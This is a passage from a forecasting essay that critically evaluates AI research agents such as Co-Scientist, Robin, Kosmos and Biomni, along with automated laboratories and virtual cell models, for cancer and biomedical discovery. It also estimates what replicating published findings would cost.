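2. Was the answer already in the literature? Connecting two known facts can be useful, but it will run out sooner than the ability to find new ones.
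3. Who did the bench work? Skilled people who run an agent's experiment may also repair its protocol and drop its worst ideas.
4. What was the comparison? A drug that kills cancer cells in a dish is evidence of an agent's skill only if drugs chosen by experts, or at random, do so less often.
5. How many failures went unreported? If 1 in 10 plausible drugs slows the growth of cells in a dish, an agent with no skill that proposes 30 drugs will still have about three successes to write about.

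### Leukaemia drugs from Google's Co-Scientist

Co-Scientist is a set of agents built on Google's Gemini models. A scientist gives it a goal in ordinary language. One agent proposes hypotheses, another checks them against the literature, and a third runs a tournament that compares them in pairs and adjusts their ratings, as in chess. A fourth agent improves the best ones, and the cycle repeats.

Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, found that the ratings of Co-Scientist's ideas kept rising the longer it ran. But Co-Scientist assigns these ratings itself, so this mainly shows that it judges its later ideas to be better. Human experts ranked proposals from Co-Scientist and three ordinary language models on 11 research goals, from 1 (best) to 4. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, but at 2.36 it was only slightly better than the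 2.5 that random ranking would give.

The laboratory tests are more informative and bear most directly on cancer. Co-Scientist searched 2,300 approved drugs for new uses against 34 types of cancer. Oncologists looked at its 30 highest-ranked candidates for acute myeloid leukaemia, a fast-growing blood cancer, and picked five to test. Three of the five (binimetinib, pacritinib and cerivastatin) worked against leukaemia cells in a dish.

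Nobody tested a comparison group of drugs, so it's hard to say how good three out of five is. If 40 percent of the drugs an oncologist might pick for such a test would have worked, five picked at random from them would include at least three successes almost a third of the time. If only 10 percent would have worked, the chance would be less than 1 percent. Google could have settled this cheaply by asking other oncologists to pick five drugs from the same 2,300 without AI, and testing both sets without telling the laboratory which was which.

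These three drugs also had earlier evidence in their favour. Doctors had even given binimetinib to leukaemia patients in a Phase 2 trial. In the laboratory, concentrations as low as 2 nanomolar halved the growth of leukaemia cells, but the benefit to patients was limited and much smaller than that result would suggest. Those patients had already had many treatments, and Co-Scientist suggested giving the drug earlier in the disease, when it may work better.

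The researchers then asked for drugs with no published preclinical evidence against this leukaemia. Experts again reviewed the candidates and chose the top three, and one of them, KIRA6, worked. A useful cancer drug has to harm cancer cells at lower doses than it harms healthy ones, and KIRA6 did so in only some of the cell lines:

| Cells | Concentration of KIRA6 that halved growth |
|---|---|
| KG-1a, leukaemia | 10 nanomolar |
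| NOMO-1, leukaemia | 144 nanomolar |
| TK6, non-cancerous blood cells | 180 nanomolar |
| HL-60, leukaemia | 870 nanomolar |
| MOLM-13, leukaemia | 1,750 nanomolar |

Gottweis and colleagues emphasise the 18-fold difference between KG-1a and the healthy cells, and suggest that the drug may work best against primitive, stem-like leukaemia cells. That could be right, but the evidence comes from one cell line. HL-60 is less sensitive to the drug than the healthy cells are. On the simplest dose-response curve, a dose that halves the growth of HL-60 would cut the growth of the healthy cells by 83 percent (870 ÷ (870 + 180)).

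It is also unclear why KIRA6 works. Co-Scientist proposed it because it blocks IRE1α, a protein that helps cells survive stress and that researchers had already studied in this leukaemia. But Mahameed and colleagues reported in 2019 that KIRA6 also strongly blocks KIT, a growth receptor that is faulty in some leukaemias. A laboratory could find out which effect matters by removing IRE1α from the cells and checking whether the drug still works.

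Co-Scientist also proposed seven drug combinations. In one leukaemia cell line, the drugs in most of the combinations worked better together than separately, but in another, some of the drugs weakened each other. Searching for combinations is a good use for an agent because 2,300 drugs make more than 2.6 million pairs, and no laboratory can test them all.

### Liver scarring and bacterial genes

The liver study did include a comparison. Gary Peltz, a geneticist at Stanford, asked Co-Scientist for drugs against liver fibrosis, the scarring that can lead to cirrhosis. It recommended three types of drug that change which genes are active. In *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, two of the three reduced scarring in organoids, small lab-grown clumps of human liver tissue. One of the effective drugs, vorinostat, is already sold as a cancer treatment.

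Peltz also tested two candidates of his own, and the AI's choices did better, according to Google DeepMind's *Uncovering repurposed medicines to fight liver fibrosis* (2026). With so few candidates, this could easily be luck. Even if neither of Peltz's worked, picking three of the five at random would include both successful candidates 3 times in 10. The idea also may not have been new. Steven O'Reilly, of the biotechnology company Alcyomics, told New Scientist in 2025 that the drugs were already well known to reduce fibrosis.

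In the third test, researchers asked Co-Scientist how certain pieces of DNA, which can carry genes for antibiotic resistance, spread between species of bacteria. The researchers had already found the answer but not yet published it. After two days, Co-Scientist's top-ranked hypothesis matched their finding that these pieces of DNA attach themselves to the tails of many different viruses that infect bacteria.

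This is a good test of whether an agent can reach an answer that isn't in its sources, although most of the clues were. José Penadés, who led the bacterial research, told New Scientist that the pieces were already in print, and his team's 2023 paper had shown that the DNA uses viral tails. The remaining step was to realise that the tails could come from viruses of other species. The researchers had also chosen a question they knew had an interesting answer. The fair comparison for the two days is the time people needed to think of the hypothesis, not the years they spent on the whole project, because Co-Scientist did none of the experiments that proved it.

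### Robin and an eye disease

Robin, from FutureHouse, also proposes drugs, but it analyses the test results and uses them to choose the next experiment. Its developers used it to look for a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of sight loss in older people. Robin searched the literature on the disease and suggested strengthening phagocytosis, in which cells at the back of the eye clear away worn-out material. It then recommended drugs and a way to test them.

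The first round turned up a laboratory chemical that blocks an enzyme called Rho kinase. Robin proposed measuring which genes the chemical affected, analysed the data, and suggested further drugs. The best was ripasudil, another Rho kinase blocker, which doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma. FutureHouse said a small team went from the idea to a submitted paper in about ten weeks. Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2026) report in *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* that the version published in *Nature* adds tests in cells taken from people.

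People did all the laboratory work and made more of the decisions than "end-to-end" suggests. In one stage, Robin wrote reports on 30 drugs, and experts decided which to test. The experts also reviewed the assays Robin suggested and appear to have used variants of them in most cases, according to an Ars Technica article reposted on Blizine (2026). Robin's developers fairly describe the approach as "semi-autonomous" in a passage quoted in the American Association for Cancer Research's *Eye on AI* (2026).

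Proposing ripasudil was also a fairly short step from what was already known. Tran's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness* lists a 2017 paper on Rho kinase as a possible drug target in retinal diseases. Apparently nobody had proposed ripasudil for this disease. How obvious the idea was wouldn't matter to a patient, but it matters to a forecaster, because an agent that mostly finds overlooked uses for existing drugs will produce a burst of candidates and then fewer.

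Robin has no direct bearing on cancer, but its data-analysis agent interprets RNA sequencing and flow cytometry, which measures thousands of cells one by one. Cancer laboratories routinely use both, so they should save time on analysis too. Olivier Elemento of Weill Cornell Medicine, quoted by Clinical Laboratory International, sees Robin and Co-Scientist as part of a shift towards "a laboratory discovery cycle with AI involved in every step", which is a weaker claim than AI doing every step alone.

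### Kosmos, Biomni and months of work in a day

Kosmos, from Edison Scientific, analyzes data and literature but does no experiments. A scientist gives it a dataset and a goal, and it runs agents for both tasks in parallel for up to 12 hours. The agents share their findings through a common record, which keeps the work coherent over about 200 agent runs. Kosmos then writes three or four reports in which every statement cites either a paper or the code behind it.

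Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, asked scientists to check 102 statements from three reports without seeing the evidence Kosmos had used. Overall, 79.4 percent were accurate, but the figure depended strongly on the type of statement:

| Type of statement | Accurate | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Result of a data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5 percent |
| Finding from the literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1 percent |
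| Interpretation combining the two | 11 of 19 | 57.9 percent |

(The counts are calculated from the published percentages and the total.) With 19 interpretations, the true rate could plausibly be between about 36 and 77 percent. Still, interpretations were the weakest category, and they matter most for choosing the next experiment because they are what a laboratory would go on to test. An average report in this sample contained 34 statements, and the reader had to identify the seven that were wrong.

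Mitchener and colleagues estimate in two ways how long the work in one Kosmos run would take a person. In an average run, Kosmos reads 1,500 papers and completes 166 analyses. At 15 minutes per paper and two hours per analysis, that is about 707 hours, or 4.1 months of full-time work. Seven academic groups that tried Kosmos estimated that its findings would have taken them 6.14 months on average.

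The count of hours measures activity, and the time saved is probably less, because a good scientist wouldn't read 1,500 papers to reach the same conclusion. The users' estimate is closer to what a forecaster wants, but it comes from collaborators who had already seen the answer when they guessed how long the work would have taken. It also leaves out the time needed to check the results. If a group needs a month to verify the reports, six months of work still shrinks to one, which is a very large gain. The users' estimate roughly doubled between the fifth and twentieth cycles of a run, so four times as much computing gave only about twice as much useful work.

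Of the seven discoveries that Mitchener and colleagues present, three repeat results that people had already reached and four add something new. In one of the repeats, Kosmos analysed chemicals in the brains of 17 mice, some of them cooled to protect the brain from injury. It concluded that cooled brains recycle the building blocks of DNA and RNA, as the original scientists had, and its figures for the changes in the top 15 chemicals matched theirs almost perfectly. This is strong evidence that Kosmos can analyse data correctly, but it doesn't make the biology more certain, because both analyses used the same mice. Kosmos also tried to rule out another explanation but couldn't do so properly, because the data recorded amounts at one moment and measuring rates would require a new experiment.

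Biomni is a general agent from Stanford with access to hundreds of biological tools and databases. Moran reports in *AI co-scientist performs biomedical research ‘at expert level’ in less time* that its developers were responding to discovery becoming slower and more expensive. Anthropic, whose models Biomni uses, reports that the agent analysed more than 450 files from wearable devices in 35 minutes, which would take people about three weeks.

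Biomni at first did less well at diagnosing rare diseases, where Claude's approach differed a lot from a clinician's. The team interviewed an expert, wrote down each step of the diagnosis and taught it to Claude, which then performed well. This suggests an easy way to improve agents if an expert can explain the procedure, but there may be no such expert for an open problem in cancer biology.

### Laboratories run by machines

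In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported a more complete loop. They connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo's automated laboratory and asked it to make protein production cheaper. The method, cell-free protein synthesis, uses the contents of broken-up cells to make a protein in a small well, so no cells have to be kept alive. GPT-5 chose the mixtures, software checked that the robots could make them, the robots ran the reactions, and the results went back to GPT-5.

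Over six rounds, the laboratory tested about 36,000 mixtures. The cost of a fluorescent test protein fell to $422 per gram, about 40 percent below the previous best of $698. People chose the problem, prepared and loaded the chemicals, and helped improve the protocols. GPT-5 beat the previous best only after they gave it web access and relevant papers.

OpenAI's result is good evidence that a language model can direct thousands of real experiments and learn from them. It is unclear whether the model did this better than simpler software would have, because the comparison was with an earlier record, not with an ordinary optimisation program using the same robots. In 2020 Borkowski and colleagues used such a program to raise cell-free protein production 34-fold after about a thousand reactions, though from a much weaker starting point. OpenAI's result also covers only one protein. Cheaper proteins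 would help cancer laboratories a little, but the cost of making a protein seldom delays a cancer drug.

The autonomous DNA laboratory that Torres describes also needed people only to restock it. But automated laboratories can make mistakes as fast as they make progress. In 2023 the A-Lab in Berkeley, which makes inorganic materials, reported that it had produced 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Other chemists re-examined the data and concluded that it had made no new materials. The robots had carried out their instructions, but the lab had misinterpreted the results. Its software had misread many of the X-ray measurements, and many of the products were compounds that chemists already knew.

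### The enzyme system Claude found in viruses

In spring 2026 Anthropic set up its own biology group and laboratory. The group's first result was the enzyme system that Torres describes, which agents found in a 21-hour search. Anthropic announced it in September in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026). News reports compared the system to CRISPR, but nobody has shown that it can edit genes.

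*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes a search in which scientists gave Claude one instruction, to find new systems built around reverse transcriptases. These enzymes copy RNA into DNA, and bacteria often use them to defend themselves against viruses. The agents searched a database of 1.9 billion groups of similar proteins without human input. One agent planned and ran each task, and a second reviewed it. They recovered about 200,000 groups of reverse transcriptases, scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes, and filed 19 reports for people to read.

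An agent made the discovery during a side investigation, when it looked at the raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme and noted that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the literature before reporting them. The system it found consists of the enzyme, a partner gene and 3 to 21 evenly spaced copies of a short repeat. It has none of the cas genes that accompany CRISPR.

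How much has been confirmed so far?

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The genes and repeats occur together in viral DNA | Found in the database |
| Cells turn the repeats into separate short RNAs | Shown by Anthropic's scientists in the laboratory |
| Infected bacteria contain a lot of these RNAs | Up to 8 percent of one virus's RNA after 15 minutes, in data that others had published |
| The enzyme is active | Not yet shown |
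| The enzyme works on these RNAs | Not yet shown |
| The system cuts, copies or pastes DNA | Not known, though the few known systems with the same features do |

Scientists could next test the finding with ordinary biochemistry, by purifying the enzyme to see whether it copies RNA, or by deleting the repeats from the virus to see what changes. A second laboratory should then repeat the work. Two weeks after the announcement, Hunt (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that the finding had led to controversy.

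Claude did more in this case than the other systems did in theirs, because it found something nobody had asked it to look for. But people did the laboratory work and chose the enzyme family, which had a long record of useful surprises. It would also help to know what became of the other 18 reports. If most of them lead to something real, the search is a reliable way to make discoveries, but if none do, this result may have been luck.

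Any benefit for cancer patients is a long way off. Japanese researchers noticed the CRISPR repeats in 1987, and biologists turned CRISPR into a gene-editing tool in 2012. Agents would probably shorten such a gap, since much of it passed before anyone realised what the repeats were for, but they can't eliminate it. Most unusual enzymes also never become tools.

### What beginners achieved with AI help

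All these systems worked with experts. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much AI models help novices working without experts. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory. They worked alone and had no instructions beyond the goals. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The three core tasks were to keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a virus of the kind used in gene therapy.

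Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2 percent) completed all three tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). In the AI group, 68.8 percent succeeded at growing cells, the task most useful in a cancer laboratory, compared with 55.3 percent of the others. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner.

The trial can't rule out a moderate benefit. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to finish, but so few people in either group did that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. After combining all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So a very large benefit is unlikely, at least for beginners with those models.

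More than a year later, some of this is out of date. The participants used models such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, and many of their problems assembling DNA arose because the models gave them wrong sequences and chemicals. Agents that can run sequence-analysis software should make far fewer of these mistakes, and Hong and colleagues mention that Biomni's newer version can run such software.

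Learning physical skills from text will probably stay difficult for longer. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because a video shows what healthy cells look like and how to handle them. People who used AI more did not do better, and their confidence in it fell during the trial. A model that watches through a camera and corrects mistakes might change this, but testing that would require a new trial.

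The result applies least to this forecast's question of how much AI speeds up trained scientists, because they can recognise a bad suggestion and already have the manual skills. But it does show that a high score on written questions about protocols is a poor guide to what happens in the lab.

### Whether agents will soon run most experiments

Optimists have a reasonable case that AI agents can make more laboratory work worth automating. Many experiments consist of moving small amounts of liquid between plates, warming them and reading a signal, which robots do well. Until recently, someone had to program every run, so automation was worthwhile only for experiments that a laboratory repeated thousands of times. An agent can write the program in minutes, so automation is becoming worthwhile for experiments done only once. Robots also work at night and record everything they do. Anthropic claims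 that Claude can now run experiments in addition to planning them, according to R&D World.

Albergotti (2026), in *AI teaches a bitter biology lesson*, goes further and argues that human expertise is a hindrance. He draws on an essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who observed that AI researchers kept building their own knowledge into their programs and kept losing to systems that learned with more computing power. On this view, biologists who pick five drugs from a list of 30 may be throwing away the best ones, and they can't know because nobody tested the other 25. But Biomni improved when an expert taught it a procedure, and Latent-Y needed an expert to notice that it was aiming at parts of a protein that a binder couldn't reach. Sutton's examples also came from fields such as chess, where a computer can play millions of games against itself, but a laboratory can't run millions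 of tumour experiments.

Anthropic aims to make research and development in the life sciences ten times as fast, according to SynBioBeta's *Anthropic Is Hiring Biologists, Building Wet Labs, and Betting Big* (2026). A new drug, which typically takes sixteen years, would then take about 19 months, less than the average Phase 1 trial takes now.

Sceptics point to three kinds of work that robots do badly. One is work that needs dexterity, such as cutting a tumour out of a mouse without damaging it or separating layers of tissue. The objects are soft, slippery and different every time, whereas most laboratory robots are built to handle identical plastic plates.

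Troubleshooting is another obstacle. If a protocol has 50 steps and each works 99 percent of the time, only 61 percent of runs will succeed (0.99⁵⁰), and someone has to find out why the rest fail. An agent can suggest causes, often good ones, but the actual cause may be something no instrument records, like the leaking gasket that misled Rodriques's laboratory. A person might notice a strange smell or a damp bench. More sensors would help, and so would running the same experiment on two machines, so this obstacle will probably shrink.

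Animal work is the hardest to automate and matters most for cancer drugs. Someone has to inject the mice, monitor them for signs of suffering, measure their tumours and meet the conditions of an ethics committee. Cameras and software already do some of the monitoring. Even complete automation would mostly save labour, because the tumours would grow no faster.

History also supports the sceptics. In 2009 Ross King and colleagues described Adam, a robot that formed hypotheses about yeast genes and tested them by itself. Seventeen years later, people still do most laboratory biology by hand. But Adam could work on only one narrow kind of problem, while today's agents can read any protocol and write the code for it, so automation will probably progress faster over the next seventeen years.

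The answer also depends on what counts as an experiment. OpenAI and Ginkgo ran 36,000 reactions in one project, while an experiment on a cancer drug might use 16 mice. If each reaction counts, agents could be running most of the world's experiments within a few years without running any mouse studies. It's therefore better to forecast each type of experiment separately. For tests in plates, including most tests of drugs on cancer cells, it's reasonable to expect agents to plan and run a large share in well-funded laboratories by about 2030. For mouse studies, agents will probably soon plan many of them and analyse the results, while people will probably still do most of the handling well into the 2030s.

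## Whether new experiments can make up for a weak literature

The strongest reply to the worry about bad literature is that laboratories may not need to trust published papers if AI agents soon run most tests in plates. A laboratory that runs itself can ignore a doubtful paper or repeat the experiment overnight, and can record every temperature, volume and failed run. People working by hand are less consistent and share less. Codon reports that only 6.8 percent of authors who offer their data on request supply them. The Transmitter's *Mass-produced science is coming. What happens to scientists?* predicts that for many factual questions in neuroscience, having an agent calculate the answer from open data will soon be easier than searching the literature.

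Cancer researchers have already corrected some of their literature with new experiments. Many papers had reported that tumour cells need a protein called MELK, and a drug against it had reached clinical trials. In 2017 Jason Sheltzer's laboratory used CRISPR to disable the MELK gene, and the cancer cells grew as well as before. Two years later the group removed the supposed targets of ten cancer drugs from cells. The drugs still killed the cells, so they must work in some other way.

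The Cancer Dependency Map, led by the Broad Institute, applies this method on a much larger scale. Its scientists have switched off nearly every gene in more than 1,000 cancer cell lines, which are tumour cells that keep dividing in the laboratory, and measured which losses slow growth. A company interested in the overactive lung enzyme could look up in minutes whether cells in a dish need it. In 2019, such screens showed that tumours with a particular DNA repair fault depend on a protein called WRN, and companies have since begun trials of drugs that block it.

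New data can therefore replace papers when one standard test answers the question. Cell models, often called virtual cells, are a harder case because they are supposed to learn from such data and predict how a cell will respond to a change that nobody has tried.

### How laboratories make the data

Most of the data on genes come from a method called Perturb-seq:

1. Scientists grow millions of cells together and give each one a piece of RNA that turns down a single gene. Different cells receive different pieces.
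2. After a few days they separate the cells and break them open.
3. They sequence the RNA from each cell. The number of copies from each gene shows how active that gene was, and the added piece shows which gene the scientists had turned down.
4. They compare those cells with untreated ones to find out which other genes became more or less active.

One experiment can test thousands of genes, and it records the ones with no effect as carefully as the ones with large effects. To test drugs, scientists treat cells in separate wells and label the cells so that they can be sequenced together.

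| Dataset | Cells measured | What was changed |
|---|---|---|
| Two early gene screens | More than 170,000 each | 1,092 genes in leukaemia cells and 1,543 in cells from the retina |
| Arc Institute's 2025 challenge | About 300,000 | 300 genes in one line of embryonic stem cells |
| Tahoe-100M | About 100 million | About 1,100 drug treatments in 50 cancer cell lines |
| Arc Virtual Cell Atlas, at its launch in 2025 | More than 300 million | Tahoe-100M, plus cells that mostly had no treatment |

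The Arc Institute is a nonprofit research organisation in California. *Nexithon Technologies' Arc Institute Virtual Cell AI* (2026) reports that Arc trained its model, State, on 167 million untreated cells and more than 100 million treated ones.

Cell counts make these datasets sound more varied than they are. Tahoe-100M has about 55,000 combinations of treatment and cell line (1,100 × 50), each with about 1,800 cells. The cells in one combination are repeated measurements of the same response, so a model has about 55,000 examples to learn from instead of 100 million. There are also far too many possible experiments to run. The 20,000 human genes make about 200 million pairs, and at 1,000 cells per pair, testing every pair in one cell type would take 200 billion cells.

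### Whether cell models beat simple averages

Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (August 2025) found in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* that none of the seven deep-learning models they tested did better than deliberately simple methods. Five of the seven were foundation models, which developers train on very large general datasets before adapting them to a task.

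A simple way to predict the effect of changing two genes is to add their separate effects. If turning down gene A lowers the activity of a third gene by 2 units and turning down gene B raises it by 1, the predicted effect of turning down both is a fall of 1 unit. This works well when the genes act independently, so a sophisticated model isn't needed in those cases. Drug developers care more about the exceptions, such as two changes that are each harmless to a tumour cell but kill it when combined.

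Another simple method always predicts the average response to all the changes in the training data, whichever gene is changed. *Systema* found that averages of this kind did about as well as three established models on ten datasets. Many disturbed cells react in similar ways, for instance by growing more slowly, so the average gets part of each response right without using any information about the particular gene. Earlier claims of success often used easier comparisons. *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* introduced a well-known model and compared it with a prediction of no change, a method based on gene networks and one older deep-learning model.

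Arc's first public competition gave similar results. More than 300 teams submitted final predictions of how stem cells would respond when Arc reduced the activity of particular genes. Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* concludes that the models did not yet consistently beat naive baselines. Almost all did worse than the baseline at predicting the exact activity of each gene. Teams also found they could raise one of the scores by exaggerating their predictions. The winners combined deep learning with ordinary statistics, such as how often each gene had responded in the training data. According to Turbine's *How did we get a regression model to the top* (2025), a type of regression model first described in 1970 came 15th.

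The second competition, in autumn 2026, was harder and closer to what biologists need. Teams had to predict the effects of turning down 300 genes in three cell lines, but received data only on untreated cells from those lines. *DeepTech深科技's Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026) reports that the leading teams looked up what had happened when other scientists turned down the same gene in a different cell line, then adjusted the result. They could do this because 298 of the 300 genes already appeared in published data from two other lines.

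The adjustments were too small. Arc measured how similar the responses to the same change were in different cell lines. The real responses had a similarity of 0.55, while the ten leading models in the validation round predicted 0.77 to 0.89. The models also predicted too many effects. A real change typically altered the activity of 22 to 44 genes significantly, but the winning model's median prediction was about 500. Scores were lowest for a line of brain tumour cells, in which turning down one gene had unusually wide effects. David Burke, an adviser to Arc, said the models added little to what a direct measurement in another cell line already shows.

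The competition offers some support for making new data. Illumina (2026), a maker of DNA sequencers, won using its own Billion Cell Atlas, which covers more than 200 disease-related cell lines. It scored 0.440, compared with 0.335 for the second-place team, while second and seventh place were only 0.020 apart. But Illumina also used different statistics, so the data may not explain the whole lead. The second-place team was two independent researchers who used only public data, from 128 studies. They spent much of their effort reconciling differences in laboratories' methods and gene names. Their result suggests that published measurements can be valuable even in papers with poor conclusions.

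*Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma* (Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues, 1 December 2026) is the best reply to the sceptics so far. It presents a language model from Google DeepMind and the University of Pennsylvania, trained on data from 564 million cells. The developers trained the model to predict only how a response differs from the average, so it gets no credit for repeating what most cells do. They compared it with eight other methods in 32 tests on changes, cells or donors that were not in its training data.

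Each score is a share of the achievable signal, because two runs of the same experiment don't fully agree. If two runs have a correlation of 0.6, for example, a model that reaches 0.3 has recovered about half of what any model could predict. CellGemma recovered 49 percent, compared with 33 percent for predicting the average response and 31 percent for the best earlier model with similarly broad coverage. CellGemma improves clearly on that average but still misses about half of the signal.

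Wang and colleagues also used CellGemma to look for compounds that could help CAR-T cells attack thyroid cancer. CAR-T cells can attack a tumour only if its cells carry the right marker, and some thyroid cancers carry very little of a marker called GPNMB. The researchers used the model to predict the effects of 15,000 compounds, then tested some of the most promising. They found compounds that raised GPNMB levels and helped CAR-T cells kill the cancer cells, though the effect varied between cell lines. Screening a whole compound library is a good use for an imperfect model because a laboratory can check the top candidates within weeks.

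Simple methods have improved too. *How Far Can Linear Go?* (2026) describes a linear method that splits each response into a part shared by all cell lines and a part specific to one. It beat State and two other deep-learning models on cell lines it had not seen before. The paper also reports that models built to predict the effect of a change did little better than chance at identifying which change caused a given effect. Drug developers usually need this second ability, because they know what a healthy cell looks like and want to find what would restore it. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* considers it unsettled whether foundation models outperform simple baselines, because the result depends partly on how researchers measure performance.

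Cell models have not made the literature unnecessary either. *Harmonised benchmarking of foundation models for single-cell and spatial transcriptomics* (2026) found that gene descriptions derived from text were especially useful for predicting one kind of stress response. CellGemma also uses known relationships between genes, many of which biologists first reported in papers.

### What it would cost to repeat 1,000 claims

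Laboratories could also repeat doubtful findings. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology cost about $2 million, or $40,000 for each of its 50 experiments and $87,000 for each of its 23 papers. A larger check like Bayer's, with 3.5 people working for nine months, would cost $525,000, assuming $200,000 per person per year.

| How thoroughly each claim is checked | Cost of 1,000 claims |
|---|---|
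| One experiment | $40 million |
| About two experiments, as in the cancer project | $87 million |
| A large company project, as at Bayer | $525 million |

Money is therefore not a serious obstacle to checking 1,000 important claims. The middle figure is just over 1 percent of what the US National Cancer Institute spends in a year. If 40 percent of the claims held up, each confirmed claim would cost about $218,000. If each claim takes nine months to check, 100 teams would finish in seven and a half years, and 1,000 teams would finish in nine months.

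Repeating one experiment from each cancer paper published in a year would cost $4 billion, more than half of the institute's budget of roughly $7 billion. This assumes $40,000 per experiment and 100,000 papers a year, the average for the 2.6 million papers that Scancar, Byrne and colleagues screened for signs of fraud. To repeat them all for 1 percent of the budget, laboratories would have to cut the cost of an experiment to $700, or about 57-fold.

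Robots alone can't achieve that. Suppose labour accounts for $25,000 of the $40,000, and chemicals, animals and equipment for the rest. Even if automation made labour free, the cost would fall only to $15,000, a 2.7-fold saving. Larger savings require smaller experiments, or many experiments that share the same materials, as in Perturb-seq. These approaches are realistic for claims about what a gene does in a cell line, but much less so for claims about tumours in mice, which did worst in the cancer project and matter most to drug companies.

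### Which claims to repeat first

A replication is worth paying for if it is likely to prevent a larger waste of money. A rough estimate of its value is:

expected saving = chance that the claim is false × chance that the replication reveals this × money that depends on the claim

Suppose a company plans to spend $5 million on a drug project based on a claim with a 40 percent chance of being true. If a replication would expose a false claim 90 percent of the time, the expected saving is 0.6 × 0.9 × $5 million, or $2.7 million. A $40,000 replication would pay for itself on any project costing more than about $74,000, and a $525,000 replication would do so on projects above about $1 million.

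This leaves out what the company loses by abandoning a good idea. If the replication misses a true effect 20 percent of the time, the company will wrongly drop 8 of every 100 projects, so it should rerun a replication that unexpectedly fails before giving up on a promising drug.

Funders should therefore start with claims that several companies or trials are about to rely on, especially those that are disputed and cheap to test. They can leave most papers alone, because nobody will build on them. Where the original data are available, an agent should reanalyse them before anyone runs a new experiment, since reanalysis costs very little and may settle the question.

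Automated laboratories can also produce false findings, for example by chance when thousands of agents search one dataset. The Transmitter suggests letting agents explore a public part of the data and confirm their findings on a part they have never seen, as in machine-learning competitions. That protects against chance, but not against a badly designed experiment. *Ai2's The hard parts of AI-assisted science* (2026) summarises a discussion in which the statistician Stephen Salerno called AI an amplifier, because it makes good study design more powerful and magnifies the effect of weak assumptions.

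### From cells in a dish to a patient

Even a perfect record of cells in a dish would leave out much of what happens in a patient. Cells in a dish have plenty of food and oxygen, and usually no blood vessels or immune cells around them. A drug reaches all of them at once, but in a patient it may never reach the middle of a tumour. Transformer notes that a breast tumour sends signals through the blood that prepare other organs for its cells before any have spread. An experiment on tumour cells alone can't show this effect on other organs.

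Cell lines also change as laboratories grow them. In 2018 Uri Ben-David and colleagues tested 321 compounds on 27 versions of the same breast cancer line. At least three-quarters of the compounds that strongly inhibited some versions had no effect on others. An automated laboratory could make its results repeatable by using one version and recording which, but those results might not apply to a patient's tumour or to another laboratory's version of the line.

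Some of the most relevant cells can't be used at all. *Arc Institute's The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) lists rare cell types, cells that do not multiply outside the body, diseased cells that change in culture, and tissues that depend on their surroundings. Arc hopes models will eventually use experiments on easier cells to predict how these cells and tissues respond. But the models did worst at that step, predicting what is particular to an unfamiliar cell.

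Sequencing destroys cells, so scientists have to compare treated cells with untreated ones instead of following the same cells over time. If a gene's average activity halves, the activity may have halved in every cell or stopped in half of them. For a cancer drug, the second pattern could mean that half of the tumour is resistant. Single-cell sequencing can distinguish the two patterns, but it can't show what the surviving cells were like before treatment. Live-seq, a method published in 2022, draws a little fluid from a cell without killing it, but it is far too slow for millions of cells.

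Outcomes that take years to appear are the hardest to record. Some breast cancers return more than ten years after treatment, and more robots won't show any sooner which patients will relapse. Jacob Kimmel, who runs the longevity company NewLimit, told Transformer that there is no practical way to scale up measurements of primate lifespan. He expects science to be limited by people's ability to gather useful observations as well as by intelligence. He thinks better AI and hardware could make self-running laboratories more realistic, but that robots are still far from matching the human hand.

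Martin Borch Jensen, the founder of Gordian Biotechnology, expects AI to be held back on questions that need "data that we can't scale". His company is trying to scale some of it by testing many gene therapies at once in a single diseased animal, with each therapy reaching different cells. This method offers the efficiency of Perturb-seq in a living animal. It works better for treatments that act on individual cells than for those whose benefit, such as longer survival, shows only in the whole animal.

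A forecaster can expect new experiments to fix the literature quickly on questions that can be answered well with cells in a dish, such as which genes a cancer cell line needs. Fixing claims about animals will probably take many years, and claims about survival will improve only as fast as patients' results come in.

### Paying for replications and negative results

Several earlier attempts to publish negative results achieved little. The *Journal of Negative Results in BioMedicine* opened in 2002 and closed in 2017, when its publisher said other journals now accepted such papers. Writing up a failed experiment takes weeks and does little for a scientist's career, so few scientists will do it just because a journal accepts the papers.

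Databases work better when reporting takes no extra effort. PubChem, a public archive run by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), holds hundreds of millions of chemical test results, most of them negative, because laboratories upload whole screens at once. Perturbation datasets have the same advantage, but they don't cover the many small experiments behind a typical cancer paper.

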